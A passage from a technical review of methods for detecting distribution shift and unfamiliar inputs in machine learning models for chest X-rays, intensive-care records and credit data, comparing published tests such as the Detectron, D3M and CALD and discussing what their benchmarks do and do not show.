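Kore and colleagues simulated shifts by changing the mix of patients. They drew a reference batch of 4,000 images that represented the hospital's population, then replaced between 5% and 50% of a second batch of the same size with images from one group of patients, such as men or people over 65. They did not alter the X-rays themselves, so their tests resemble constructed splits, although they call the shifts synthetic.

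Sensitivity varied widely between patient groups. The combined test detected a shift when 5% of the batch was replaced with patients aged 18 to 35, but patients over 65 had to replace 30%. This is partly because young adults were much rarer. They made up 6% of patients, so replacing 5% of the batch raised their share by 4.7 percentage points, to nearly 11%. People over 65 already made up 62%, so replacing 30% raised their share by only 11.4 points. Rarity cannot explain the whole difference, because detection still required a larger change in share for the older group, and the tests detected extra inpatients (57% of patients) better than extra outpatients (19%). A hospital that relied on one of these tests could therefore miss a change that mainly affects its older patients.

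The results also depended on batch size. When the researchers added men, batches of 4,000 triggered an alarm once the replacement reached 40%, whereas with batches of 500 the p-value never fell below 0.1. A developer who had tried only this simulated change in sex would have concluded that 500 images were too few, even though batches of that size were enough to detect the natural shift caused by COVID-19. Conversely, detecting a pandemic with 500 images does not show that the same monitor would detect an ageing population.

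The average AUROC also barely changed under most of the simulated shifts. Performance on individual findings was more sensitive, but 14 noisy curves are hard to follow, and Kore and colleagues suggest a batch test as a simpler way to tell when to look more closely.

### Alarms when the predictions stay the same

In the COVID-19 test, it is hard to know whether the change affected the classifier in a way that AUROC missed. Badea and colleagues constructed a change for which the answer is certain. A classifier's last layer computes its logits from the features h as z = Wh + b. If we add a vector v with Wv = 0, the logits stay the same:

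W(h + v) + b = Wh + b

For example, if the only logit is 2h₁ − h₂, adding 1 to h₁ and 2 to h₂ changes both features but not the logit. The classifiers in this study have 1,024 features and only 18 outputs, so their features can change in many directions without changing the logits.

Badea and colleagues moved the features of two chest X-ray classifiers along these directions by three different amounts, without changing any prediction. An MMD test on the features correctly detected a change in all six cases, while a test on five of the logits detected no change in any of them.

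They then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, including noise, blur, rotation and changes in contrast. Across the two classifiers, the feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit test in 52%. On unaltered images, each test raised one or two false alarms in 30 tries. For the typical image change, about 87% of the squared movement in the features was along directions that don't affect the five logits, so the constructed case is less artificial than it looks.

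To find out which signals predict harm, they fitted a simple model on nine of the ten families of image change with one classifier, then tested it on the remaining family with the other classifier. They measured harm as the rise in the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Always guessing the average harm gave a mean error of 0.0148. Using the shift in the average predicted probabilities reduced this to 0.0068, while neither feature-based signal did better than guessing the average.

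The result reversed when harm was measured as a loss of AUROC. A feature-based signal had the lowest error, and the shift in average probabilities did worse than guessing. One reason is that the Brier score and the average probabilities both depend on the values of the classifier's probabilities, whereas AUROC depends only on how the classifier ranks patients. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of error matters before choosing a monitor.

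All 30 image changes were synthetic, so the 97% and 52% figures may not apply to a new scanner. The two classifiers were also rather weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the planned minimum of 0.75. Two other networks with AUROCs above 0.75 showed a similar pattern, with feature alarms in 57 of 60 cases and logit alarms in 36.

In the tests by Kore and colleagues, by contrast, the classifier's outputs alone were nearly as sensitive as outputs and image features together. This is probably because a different mix of patients has a different mix of diseases, which changes the predictions, whereas a slightly blurred X-ray may get the same prediction as before. Badea and colleagues describe work by Roschewitz and colleagues that uses features and outputs together to identify whether the images, the prevalence of the disease, or both have changed. That would help a hospital decide whether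 to inspect a scanner or adjust the model to a new population.

### Disagreement between models

A harmless shift can also be large. *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) gives the example of blacking out the corners of handwritten digit images. A simple network still labels nearly every digit correctly because the digits are in the middle.

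Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) proposed the Detectron in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* to detect only shifts that could harm the model. It trains a second model to do well on the training data while disagreeing with the deployed model on the new batch. This is difficult if the new patients resemble the training patients, because changing the answers for new patients tends to change them for similar known patients too. If the new patients are unlike any in the training data, the second model can change their answers and still do well on the training data. When the second model can disagree easily, the training data therefore do not determine the right answers for the new patients.

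For N classes, the second model minimises its usual loss on the training data plus λ times a disagreement loss on each new input x:

L(x) = −(1/(N − 1)) · Σ log q_c(x), summed over every class c except the deployed model's answer

Here q_c(x) is the probability the second model gives to class c. With two classes, this amounts to training on the opposite answer. The weight is λ = 1/(m + 1) for a batch of m inputs. With 50 new patients, disagreeing on all of them counts for 50/51, slightly less than getting one more training example right, so agreement on the known data takes priority.

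The Detectron trains up to five such models in turn, each on the inputs for which the earlier ones did not disagree. It then records the share of the batch on which any of them disagreed. To set a threshold, it repeats the procedure on 100 batches of held-out ID data. If the models disagreed on at most 12 of 50 patients in 95 of those runs, for instance, disagreement on 20 of 50 new patients would trigger an alarm. A second version compares how uncertain the models' averaged predictions are on new and known data.

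Ginsberg and colleagues tested both versions on three natural shifts that lower accuracy. The heart data contain nine measurements per patient, such as age and cholesterol. Patients from Cleveland and Hungary are ID, and those from Switzerland and Long Beach are OOD. The tissue data are the same images from a new hospital that Jaeger and colleagues used. CIFAR-10.1 consists of new photographs collected to match CIFAR-10 as closely as possible. The table gives the TPR (%) at 5% FPR for batches of 10 or 50.

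| | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 | Tissue, 10 | Tissue, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier outputs (BBSD) | 13 | 46 | 16 | 87 | 12 |
| MMD with a learned φ | 9 | 27 | 42 | 69 | 5 |
| Classifier trained to tell the batches apart | 15 | 98 | 11 | 59 | 4 |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 13 | 64 | 14 | 82 | 68 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 24 | 82 | 97 | 96 | 83 |
| Detectron, uncertainty | 45 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 92 |

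On CIFAR-10.1, two of the ordinary two-sample tests flagged no more batches than expected by chance, so they missed a subtle natural shift that the Detectron usually caught. In the heart data, Ginsberg found that each measurement had a similar distribution in the two groups of hospitals, but the AUROC of a small network fell from 0.85 to 0.42. The Detectron's advantage on the heart data may come partly from its model, since it used boosted decision trees while most of the other methods used a small neural network.

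These tests show that the Detectron can detect harmful shifts from few patients, but not how often it ignores harmless ones, because every shift in the table was harmful. The method also requires the hospital to keep the training data and train new models for every batch. If that training runs too long, a flexible network learns to disagree on everything, including familiar patients, and the test becomes useless. A model that is too simple may be unable to disagree even on unfamiliar patients.

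### Seven hospitals' records

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed D3M to avoid the retraining. The deployed network's last layer produces a range of plausible logits for each patient. D3M draws 5,000 sets of predictions from these ranges and finds the set that disagrees most with the model's ordinary predictions on the batch. It compares that set's disagreement rate with a threshold based on the same measurement for 1,000 batches of ID patients. Once the threshold is set, the hospital needs neither the training data nor labels.

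They tested D3M on more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, using a model that predicts death within 14 days from about 900 features, such as laboratory results and diagnoses. To test it on a natural shift, they developed the model on patients from before 2018 and monitored it over each half-year from 2018 to 2021, in batches of 200. The model's performance fell little or not at all, although the period included the start of the pandemic. D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the methods they compared it with.

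To test a shift that did harm the model, they split patients by age. They trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on batches in which the share of patients over 85 ranged from 0% to 100%. Performance fell clearly as that share grew, and D3M and all the other methods raised alarms. This is unsurprising given how different the groups are, with a death rate of 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one.

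In these records, the natural shift tested only whether D3M avoids false alarms, while the constructed split tested only whether it raises an alarm when it should. A gradual natural change that harmed the model would have tested both, but no such change appeared in the data after 2018.

The evidence that D3M detects harmful natural shift comes from the public datasets that Ginsberg and colleagues used. D3M flagged 38% of batches of 10 heart patients, 69% of batches of 50 and 99% of batches of 200. On tissue from the new hospital, it flagged 89% of batches of 10 and 99% of batches of 50. Results for the heart patients varied widely between training runs. D3M flagged 25% of batches of 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 28 points, so some trained monitors would hardly ever have raised an alarm.

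The comparison with the Detectron in the same paper somewhat favours D3M. Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs in which D3M's false alarm rate was below 10%, while their figures for the other methods match those that Ginsberg and colleagues measured at a 5% false alarm rate. Nguyen and colleagues also left out the Detectron's uncertainty version, which did better on the heart data. They chose D3M's settings partly by how often it flagged the shifted data, which a hospital cannot do before the shift occurs.

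A shift can also harm the model without making disagreement easier than it is on ID data. Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M detects such a shift hardly more often than it raises false alarms, and they show that this failure is more likely when the deployed model was inaccurate to begin with. No method that uses only the inputs can detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If a new treatment halves the death rate among patients with the same test results, the old model will overestimate their risk, but the incoming records may look exactly as before.

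*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same approach can work with models that are hard to retrain, in this case pretrained models of tabular data.

### Evidence for regulators

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guiding principles for good machine learning practice in medical devices. Kore and colleagues cite these principles among the guidelines that call for developers and hospitals to evaluate a model thoroughly on the patients it will serve and to monitor it for safety. They argue that a batch test can help by showing when the model needs a new evaluation.

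A two-sample test can provide evidence that the incoming data have changed, but not that the model still works. The Detectron and D3M come closer to measuring harm, but only for changes that appear in the inputs. Evidence about performance requires knowing the correct answers for at least some patients.

The usefulness of an unlabelled test depends on how quickly the true labels arrive. For the model that predicts death within 14 days, the hospital knows every outcome after two weeks. But at the death rates in those hospitals, a batch of 200 patients would include only about 6 to 9 deaths, so an AUROC from one batch would be very imprecise. D3M could raise an alarm on the same batch immediately, and the hospital could then check the outcomes of several batches together. For an X-ray classifier, where a radiologist may have to label each image by hand, the hospital could use a batch test to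 decide when to pay for new labels.

Batch tests can also show when a labelled sample no longer represents the hospital's patients. Suppose a model is correct for 95% of men and 75% of women, and the hospital checks it every month on 90 men and 10 women, which was once its patient mix. The measured accuracy is 93%. If the mix reverses, the true accuracy falls to 77%, but the monthly check still gives 93%. A two-sample test comparing incoming patients with those in the monthly check could reveal the mismatch, and the hospital could then draw a new sample.

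## Patient records: rescaled values and real patient groups

A batch test can show that a hospital's patients have changed, but a doctor reading one patient's predicted risk needs to know whether that patient is unlike those in the training data. The model's input is often a row of laboratory values, diagnoses and demographics. Researchers can create a synthetic shift by changing a number in the row, or test on real patients from a group absent from the training data.

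### Uncertainty scores in intensive care

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, tested detectors on both synthetic and natural shift, using models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. The data came from two public databases, MIMIC-III, which covers one hospital in Boston, and eICU, which covers hospitals across the United States. They took 14 measurements, such as heart rate, blood glucose and blood pH, from each patient's first 48 hours. For each measurement they computed six statistics (such as the mean, the maximum and the number of readings) over seven stretches of time, giving 14 × 6 × 7 = 588 numbers per patient.

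The simplest models were a logistic regression and a small neural network, with and without temperature scaling. The other methods made several predictions per patient, using dropout, ensembles or Bayes by Backprop, a form of variational inference. One kind of ensemble was the anchored ensemble, in which training pulls each member towards its own random weights to keep the members different.

With several predictions, one can measure the uncertainty of their average or how much they disagree. If two networks each predict a 50% risk of death and another two predict 90% and 10%, both pairs average 50%, which has the maximum entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information subtracts the mean entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of their average. This gives 0 bits for the first pair and 0.53 for the second, so it responds only to disagreement.

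For comparison, Ulmer and colleagues trained two detectors that do not use the mortality model. One was an autoencoder, and the other, probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA), describes the training rows by a few main directions of variation. They tested everything in three ways:

- **Synthetic shift.** They multiplied one of the 588 numbers by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in every test row, and repeated this for 100 different numbers.
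- **Constructed splits.** They removed a group of patients from the training data and used it as OOD data. The groups included newborns, men, women, two ethnic groups, emergency and planned admissions, and patients with certain diagnoses.
- **Natural shift.** They trained on one database and used the other as OOD data.

A good detector should spot larger alterations more easily. Most of the uncertainty scores did worse as the scaling factor grew, with AUROCs far below chance, so the models were more confident about the corrupted rows than about the originals. The exceptions were the autoencoder, PPCA, the anchored ensemble and Bayes by Backprop. But Bayes by Backprop was a poor predictor of death, with an AUROC of 0.63 on MIMIC-III compared with 0.85 for the ordinary network. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that it was uncertain because it had learned too little.

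On the patient groups, nearly every method failed, including the autoencoder and PPCA. The only group that they could detect was newborns. Missing a group is not always harmful, though. The ordinary network still predicted deaths with an AUROC of about 0.85 among men and 0.88 among planned admissions when it had trained without them. For emergency admissions the figure was 0.74, and the uncertainty scores barely did better than chance at detecting them. (Emergency patients make up 87% of the data, so some of that loss may come from training on so few patients.)

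These groups were hard to detect even though they differed from the other patients in many ways. In eICU, 81% of the 588 numbers had a significantly different mean for planned admissions. But with roughly 4,600 planned admissions and 22,000 other patients, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations is significant at the 1% level, and a number that differs by that much separates individual patients with an AUROC of only 0.51.

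The autoencoder and PPCA detected patients from the other database much more easily, and a plot of the two databases showed almost no overlap. The anchored ensemble and Bayes by Backprop detected eICU patients fairly well after training on MIMIC-III, but not MIMIC-III patients after training on eICU, so Ulmer and colleagues do not consider even these successes reliable. The mortality models worked well on the other database, where the ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.87 in both directions. The natural shift that was easiest to detect therefore did not visibly worsen how the models ranked patients by risk.

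### Confidence far from the training data

A model with one input is enough to show how a corrupted value can raise confidence. Suppose a logistic regression predicts death from blood glucose x, in millimoles per litre:

P(death) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z = 0.2x − 3

Suppose also that the training patients had a mean glucose of 7 with a standard deviation of 3. The table shows a patient whose true value is 5. The last column is the distance from the training mean, measured in standard deviations and then squared, which is the one-variable version of the squared Mahalanobis distance.

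| Recorded glucose | z | Risk of death | MSP | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | −2 | 12% | 0.88 | 0.4 |
| 15 (× 3) | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 7 |
| 50 (× 10) | 7 | 99.9% | 0.999 | 205 |
| 500 (× 100) | 97 | 100% | 1.000 | 27,000 |

MSP is lowest at a glucose value of 15, which a patient with diabetes might well have, and highest at 500, which is impossible. The model learned from ordinary patients that higher glucose means higher risk, and its formula extends that trend without limit. The distance also keeps growing as glucose rises, but a large distance leads to a flag.

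*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves a similar result for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its logits follow a linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a. If one value in a row keeps growing, the row eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. If all the rates are non-zero and different, the logit with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin, and the probability of its class approaches 1.

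An ensemble of such networks also settles at a fixed level of uncertainty. For example, if eight of ten members predict a 100% risk of death and two predict 0%, the average risk stays at 80% however extreme the input becomes. The detector then flags the input only if the ensemble's confidence on ordinary patients is usually above 80%. This may explain why the anchored ensemble, whose members vary more, did better on altered values.

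Other kinds of model can behave differently. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, study pretrained models that predict from a table of labelled examples. In their simplified account, confidence returns to the base rate far from those examples. That would not necessarily help here, because if 7% of patients die, a model that returns to the base rate still predicts survival with 93% confidence.

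The theorem explains the failures on rescaled values better than those on patient groups. It describes what happens as a number grows without limit, whereas patients with planned admissions usually have an ordinary heart rate and blood pH.

### A larger benchmark

The 2020 tests included few distance-based detectors. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) added many more in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, using eICU and MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. Filtering left 54,826 patients in eICU and 18,180 in MIMIC-IV. They compared seven density-based detectors, including autoencoders, which they count as density-based, with 17 that work on a trained classifier. They ran those 17 on each of three mortality models: a plain multilayer network (MLP), a ResNet adapted to tables, and a transformer.

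They again used three types of OOD data. They multiplied single numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000, used each database as OOD data for the other, and split each database by attributes such as age, sex and ethnicity. For the age test, patients over 70 were ID and the rest OOD. In MIMIC-IV they also trained on patients first admitted to the cardiovascular unit and tested on those from other units. The table gives AUROCs.

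| | Autoencoder | Mahalanobis, ResNet | MSP, ResNet | MSP, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **eICU as ID** | | | | |
| One number × 10 | 0.805 | 0.744 | 0.494 | 0.509 |
| One number × 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.913 | 0.168 | 0.713 |
| Other database | 0.965 | 0.969 | 0.636 | 0.743 |
| Not white | 0.551 | 0.584 | 0.513 | 0.484 |
| Aged 70 or under | 0.500 | 0.516 | 0.471 | 0.481 |
| **MIMIC-IV as ID** | | | | |
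| One number × 10 | 0.764 | 0.724 | 0.522 | 0.484 |
| One number × 1,000 | 0.866 | 0.854 | 0.231 | 0.629 |
| Other database | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.195 | 0.661 |
| Other care units | 0.794 | 0.740 | 0.650 | 0.776 |
| Aged 70 or under | 0.568 | 0.554 | 0.539 | 0.534 |

MSP's AUROC on the ResNet falls as the scaling factor grows, showing the overconfidence that the theorem predicts. The transformer mostly avoids this. Azizmalayeri and colleagues credit its attention mechanism, which relates the inputs to one another, but in their two-dimensional example the transformer's confidence still grows in some directions away from the data.

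The Mahalanobis distance on the ResNet did about as well as the autoencoder on altered values and on the other database. A detector attached to a classifier can therefore work on patient records, although the 2020 results could suggest otherwise. The failures came mainly from scores computed from the classifier's output.

### From extreme values to patient groups

Detectors that did well on extreme values did poorly on most of the real patient groups. Several had an AUROC above 0.90 on eICU numbers multiplied by 1,000, but none exceeded 0.57 for age or 0.56 for sex in either database. The highest AUROC for ethnicity was 0.61.

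An AUROC slightly above 0.5 may not show that a detector recognises unfamiliar patients. The autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.551 when trained on white patients and tested on everyone else. When it was trained on African American patients, its AUROC was 0.474, so it tended to rate patients from other groups as slightly more typical than African American patients. Whichever group it was trained on, it may have been responding to unusual measurements that are a little more common in some groups.

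The care units are the main exception. There, MSP on the transformer did almost as well as the autoencoder, even though it was far worse at detecting altered values. A likely reason is that MSP partly measures how ill a patient is. A mortality model is most confident about patients who will almost certainly survive, and many patients in a cardiovascular unit are recovering from planned surgery. Patients in other units may be at higher risk, which would bring their predictions closer to 50%. The same effect would make MSP perform worse when the new group is healthier, and Ulmer and colleagues found that uncertainty scores failed especially badly on planned admissions.

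Comparing the detectors' rankings on synthetic and real shift shows how far the synthetic test can be trusted. The rank correlations below, calculated from the published AUROCs for MIMIC-IV, compare results on values multiplied by 1,000 with results on the two kinds of real patients, across the 17 detectors on each network.

| | Other database | Other care units |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.86 | 0.13 |
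| ResNet | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Transformer | 0.82 | 0.18 |

These correlations are rough because several of the 17 detectors are close variants of MSP. Still, the detectors' results on altered values predicted how well they would recognise patients from the other database, but poorly predicted how well they would recognise patients from other units of the same hospital.

The other database may resemble an extreme value because the hospitals record data differently. The inputs in both studies include the number of readings, so if one hospital's monitors store heart rate more often, all its patients would look unusual, even if they were similar to patients elsewhere. If so, a near-perfect AUROC on the other database shows that the detector can distinguish recording systems, which is useful to know when installing a model, but it is little evidence about the patients themselves.

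A more recent detector gave much the same result. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, used a type of network that learns a flexible curve for each input. Training changes a curve only near the values that occur in the training data. Their detector compares the trained network with an untrained copy and flags a patient when the two respond alike, because the patient's values then fall on parts of the curves that training never reached. They applied it to the features of a transformer trained on eICU:

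| | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 | Ethnicity | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New detector | 0.646 | 0.830 | 0.898 | 0.614 | 0.505 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.599 | 0.795 | 0.875 | 0.585 | 0.508 |

The new detector improved on the Mahalanobis distance for all three factors and for ethnicity, but it was still at chance for age.

The age test is harder than real use in one way. Canevaro and colleagues explain that the benchmark removes the attribute used for the split, so a detector has to infer a patient's age from measurements such as heart rate and glucose. A hospital usually knows the age, so if developers trained a model only on patients over 70, a one-line rule could flag everyone younger. The test is more informative about how well detectors find differences that nobody recorded.

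### Unit errors and faulty feeds

Multiplying a laboratory value by 10 is closer to a real fault than most of the corruptions applied to photographs. A clerk can misplace a decimal point, and a device can send values in the wrong unit. The number for a glucose concentration is 18 times as large in milligrams per decilitre as in millimoles per litre, so a normal reading of 5 millimoles per litre becomes 90. A model that receives the value in the wrong unit could predict a very high risk of death for a healthy patient, and a detector that catches the error would prevent that mistake.

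The published tests imitate such faults only loosely. They multiply one derived number at a time, such as the mean heart rate over the first day, but leave the maximum unchanged, so the mean can end up several times larger than the maximum. An actual unit error would change the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation in all seven stretches of time, which is 28 of the 588 numbers. It could also make values smaller, as when a blood pressure of 90 millimetres of mercury is recorded as 12 kilopascals, but neither study tested division.

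The largest scaling factors are the least useful to test, because a simple range check would catch a blood pH of 7,400. A detector is more useful when the wrong value is possible for some patients but does not fit this patient's other measurements. The autoencoder's AUROC of about 0.8 at a factor of 10 is therefore more relevant than its 0.9 at a factor of 1,000, and 0.8 is too low to rely on the detector alone. If a faulty feed alters the same column for every patient, a batch test should detect it quickly.

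Patients from a new population rarely differ by a single extreme value. Their values may all be ordinary but occur together in different proportions, or the same values may carry a different risk. A developer can test how a model handles such patients by holding out several groups in turn, as Ulmer and colleagues did, and measuring how many patients the detector flags and how well the model predicts their outcomes. For emergency admissions, these two measurements revealed a weakness that rescaling values could not have shown.

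## Credit and income data

A lender uses numbers such as income, debts and past payments to predict whether a borrower will repay, but it may wait a year or more to find out. In the meantime, its data can change. A recession can make borrowers with the same income and debts default more often. A new advertising channel can bring in younger applicants. The lender can also start offering longer loans or accepting weaker credit scores, which changes both who applies and how likely they are to repay.

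### Late and missing labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) gives credit scoring as an example of a task whose labels cannot arrive immediately, because the prediction concerns the future. The labels are also incomplete, since a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, the model approves 700, and 35 of those default, a rate of 5%. The applicants then change, and the model approves only 600 out of 1,000, of whom 30 default, which is still 5%. If the 100 additional people it refused would all have repaid, the lender has lost good customers and those people have lost loans, but the repayment records look normal. The lower approval rate is a warning, but it would be correct if the new applicants were riskier.

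Checking whether a detector's alarms are correct requires labels, even though running the detector does not. In lending, the label is repayment, which lenders observe only for people who received credit. The two public credit datasets discussed below have the same limitation, so they cannot be used to test how a detector would treat people a lender turned away.

### How much accuracy a shift can cost

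Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 tasks in which a classifier is trained on one part of a real dataset and tested on another. The credit task is to predict whether people repay a home equity line of credit (HELOC), a loan secured on their house. Gardner and colleagues split the borrowers into two groups by an outside company's estimate of their risk. The best tuned baseline model's accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points (standard error 2.9) from one group to the other. The accuracy of a model that predicts income fell by only 1.3 points when it was tested on people in another region of the United States.

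The HELOC task uses a constructed split that creates a severe shift. The outside estimate is meant to predict repayment, so dividing borrowers by it almost guarantees that the groups repay at different rates. A lender could still face a similar shift if it trained a model on low-risk customers and then lowered its minimum credit score.

Across the benchmark's 15 tasks and 19 kinds of model, a model's ID accuracy and the change in the label distribution together explained 99% of the variance in OOD accuracy. Methods designed to cope with label changes did not remove this relationship. Detectors that use only the inputs could miss such changes, because a recession could double the default rate before applicants' recorded incomes and debts change much.

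TableShift compares classifiers rather than detectors. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a statistically significant change in accuracy, so the benchmark would be a poor test of whether a detector ignores harmless shifts.

### How CALD reads disagreement

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen and colleagues tested detectors on both harmful and harmless shifts. The models they monitored, TabPFN and TabICL, are prior-fitted networks (PFNs). Developers train such a network once, on millions of artificial tables. A lender can then give it a table D of past borrowers with their outcomes, add a new applicant x, and get a prediction without any further training. The network approximates

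p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here θ stands for one process that could have produced the table. The prediction averages over many such processes, with more weight on those that fit the past borrowers well. During training on artificial data, the labelled rows and the new rows always come from the same process, so the network isn't trained to handle a shift between them.

Training new models for every batch, as Detectron does, is impractical with a large pretrained network. Nguyen and colleagues propose CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), which briefly retrains only the decoder, the last part of the network:

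1. Set aside 128 labelled ID rows, called the anchor.
2. Take a batch of 128 other rows and record the network's predictions for them.
3. Train the decoder for 50 steps to predict the anchor's labels correctly while disagreeing with its own recorded predictions on the batch.
4. Record the final loss on the anchor, then restore the original decoder.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 50 ID batches to learn the usual range of the loss. Raise an alarm if a new batch gives a loss below the 5th percentile.

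A low loss triggers the alarm because, as with Detectron, disagreement on unfamiliar rows interferes less with the known ones. Let gₐ be the gradient of the anchor loss and gₑ the gradient of the disagreement loss. One small step with learning rate η changes the anchor loss by about

−η(‖gₐ‖² + gₐ · gₑ)

Suppose gₐ = (1, 0). If the batch resembles the anchor, the two aims conflict, and gₑ might be (−1.5, 0). The anchor loss then rises by 0.5η. If the batch is unfamiliar, gₑ might be (0, 1.5), which does not interfere with gₐ, and the anchor loss falls by η.

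With 50 calibration batches, the method's false alarm rate on ID data is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%, if the settings are fixed in advance. The method has no similar guarantee of detecting realistic shifts. The proof of detection covers only extreme shifts, and its main condition failed on all ten datasets where Nguyen and colleagues estimated it. But when they measured the gradients directly, the difference had the predicted sign on nine of the ten.

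### Where the harm margin comes from

Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 existing detectors on 14 datasets. To decide which shifts deserved an alarm, they measured TabPFN's accuracy on ten batches of 128 rows from each side of a shift, or N = 1,280 rows. If nothing has changed, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measured accuracy falls by more than Δ:

P(measured drop > Δ) ≤ exp(−NΔ²)

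Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives the margin:

Δ* = √(ln 20 / N) = √(2.996 / 1,280) ≈ 0.048

A shift counts as harmful if accuracy falls by more than 4.8 points, and as benign otherwise. Seven of the 14 shifts are harmful under this rule.

The margin for calling a shift harmful depends on sample size, not on how large a drop in accuracy the lender can tolerate. Splitting credit-card customers by education lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, from 84.7% to 81.9%. That is within the margin for 1,280 rows on each side, so the shift counts as benign. With about 3,800 rows on each side, the same drop would count as harmful.

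Hoeffding's inequality is also very conservative because it does not use the measured accuracies. If the rows are independent, the normal approximation gives this 2.8-point drop a standard error of about 1.5 points, and drops above 2.4 points would be significant at the 5% level. "Benign" therefore means only that the drop was not significant under a strict test, which does not show that the shift is harmless.

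Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of harm in lending. Suppose a missed default costs $10,000 and refusing a good customer costs $500 in lost profit. A model that misses 20 defaults and refuses 80 good customers costs the lender $240,000. After a shift, it might miss 60 defaults and refuse 40 good customers. Its accuracy is unchanged, since it still makes 100 errors, but the cost rises to $620,000.

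### Education, the 2008 crisis and income

Four of the seven benign shifts concern money:

- **Credit default.** The data describe credit-card clients in Taiwan, including their credit limits and six months of bills and payments. University-educated clients are ID and those who attended graduate school are OOD.
- **Bank marketing.** A Portuguese bank recorded telephone calls to customers. Calls from May to August 2008 are ID and calls from October and November are OOD, which leaves out September, when Lehman Brothers collapsed.
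- **Folktables.** The model predicts income from US census survey data and moves from one state to another.
- **Adult Income.** The model predicts income from 1994 census records. Men are ID and women are OOD.

The table gives the percentage of OOD batches that set off an alarm. The relative Mahalanobis score is a row's distance to the nearest class minus its distance to the whole training set.

| | Credit default | Bank marketing | Folktables | Adult Income |
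|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy, points | −2.8 | −4.4 | −3.1 | +9.4 |
| MSP | 45 | 100 | 47 | 100 |
| Energy | 100 | 58 | 14 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis | 100 | 95 | 88 | 100 |
| KNN | 100 | 100 | 77 | 100 |
| MMD | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 8 | 95 | 28 | 31 |
| CALD with TabPFN | 100 | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| CALD with TabICL | 24 | 100 | 58 | 0 |

The energy score, the Mahalanobis distance and KNN raised an alarm for every batch of credit data. Clients who attended graduate school tend to have higher credit limits and different payment patterns, so the alarms correctly indicated a shift. Relative Mahalanobis raised an alarm for only 8% of batches, but it also detected only 40% to 67% of batches in five of the seven harmful cases.

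CALD raised an alarm on the credit data every time it monitored TabPFN, and 24% of the time with TabICL. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that TabICL does better on shifts between groups because its decoder is roughly ten times as large. But on Folktables, CALD raised far fewer alarms with TabPFN than with TabICL, so a lender could not assume that either model would give fewer false alarms.

Bank marketing is the closest of the four to a natural shift over time. The researchers chose the split date but did not create the change, and a bank using the model that autumn would have encountered the data in the same order. The shift is not difficult to detect, because the inputs include interest rates and consumer confidence, both of which changed abruptly. Nearly all the detectors raised frequent alarms, which the benchmark counts as false. This seems unfair, because the 4.4-point loss, though just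 below the margin, is more than three standard errors from zero by the normal approximation, and a bank would probably have wanted the warning.

CALD has a perfect record on Adult Income only because its rule ignores increases in anchor loss. The loss separated batches of women from batches of men with an AUROC of 1.000, but it was higher for women, and CALD raises an alarm only when the loss is low. CALD avoided an alarm more than 85% of the time in six of the 14 combinations of benign dataset and model, and in four of those six the loss rose instead of falling.

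The choice of learning rate adds to this doubt. For each dataset and model, Nguyen and colleagues chose the largest of three rates at which the order of the ID and OOD anchor losses became stable. This required known OOD data, which a lender would not have before the shift. In the same four cases, the order was not stable at either of the two higher rates, so they used the lowest. They acknowledge that their false alarm guarantee does not cover this procedure, and report that a single fixed rate gives similar detection on average. That average covers many datasets, so it doesn't show whether CALD would still avoid alarms on the income data with a fixed rate.

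Nguyen and colleagues also tested Drift-Resilient TabPFN, a version trained on artificial data that change over time, but it did little to improve OOD accuracy. Its accuracy was 0.4 points lower than ordinary TabPFN's on credit default and 0.1 points higher on bank marketing.

### Varying harm and novelty separately

A large change in the inputs can be harmful or harmless, depending on which cases become more common. Suppose a lender's customers are 70% salaried, 20% self-employed and 10% retired, and its model is wrong for 10%, 30% and 10% of them respectively. The overall error rate is 14%. If the salaried share falls to 40% and the retired share rises to 40%, the error rate stays at 14%. If the self-employed share rises to 50% instead, the error rate becomes 20%. Both changes are equally large, since each moves 30% of the customers from one group to another, but only the second raises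 the error rate.

Nguyen and colleagues express this point as an identity:

accuracy loss = E[(r − 1) · ℓ]

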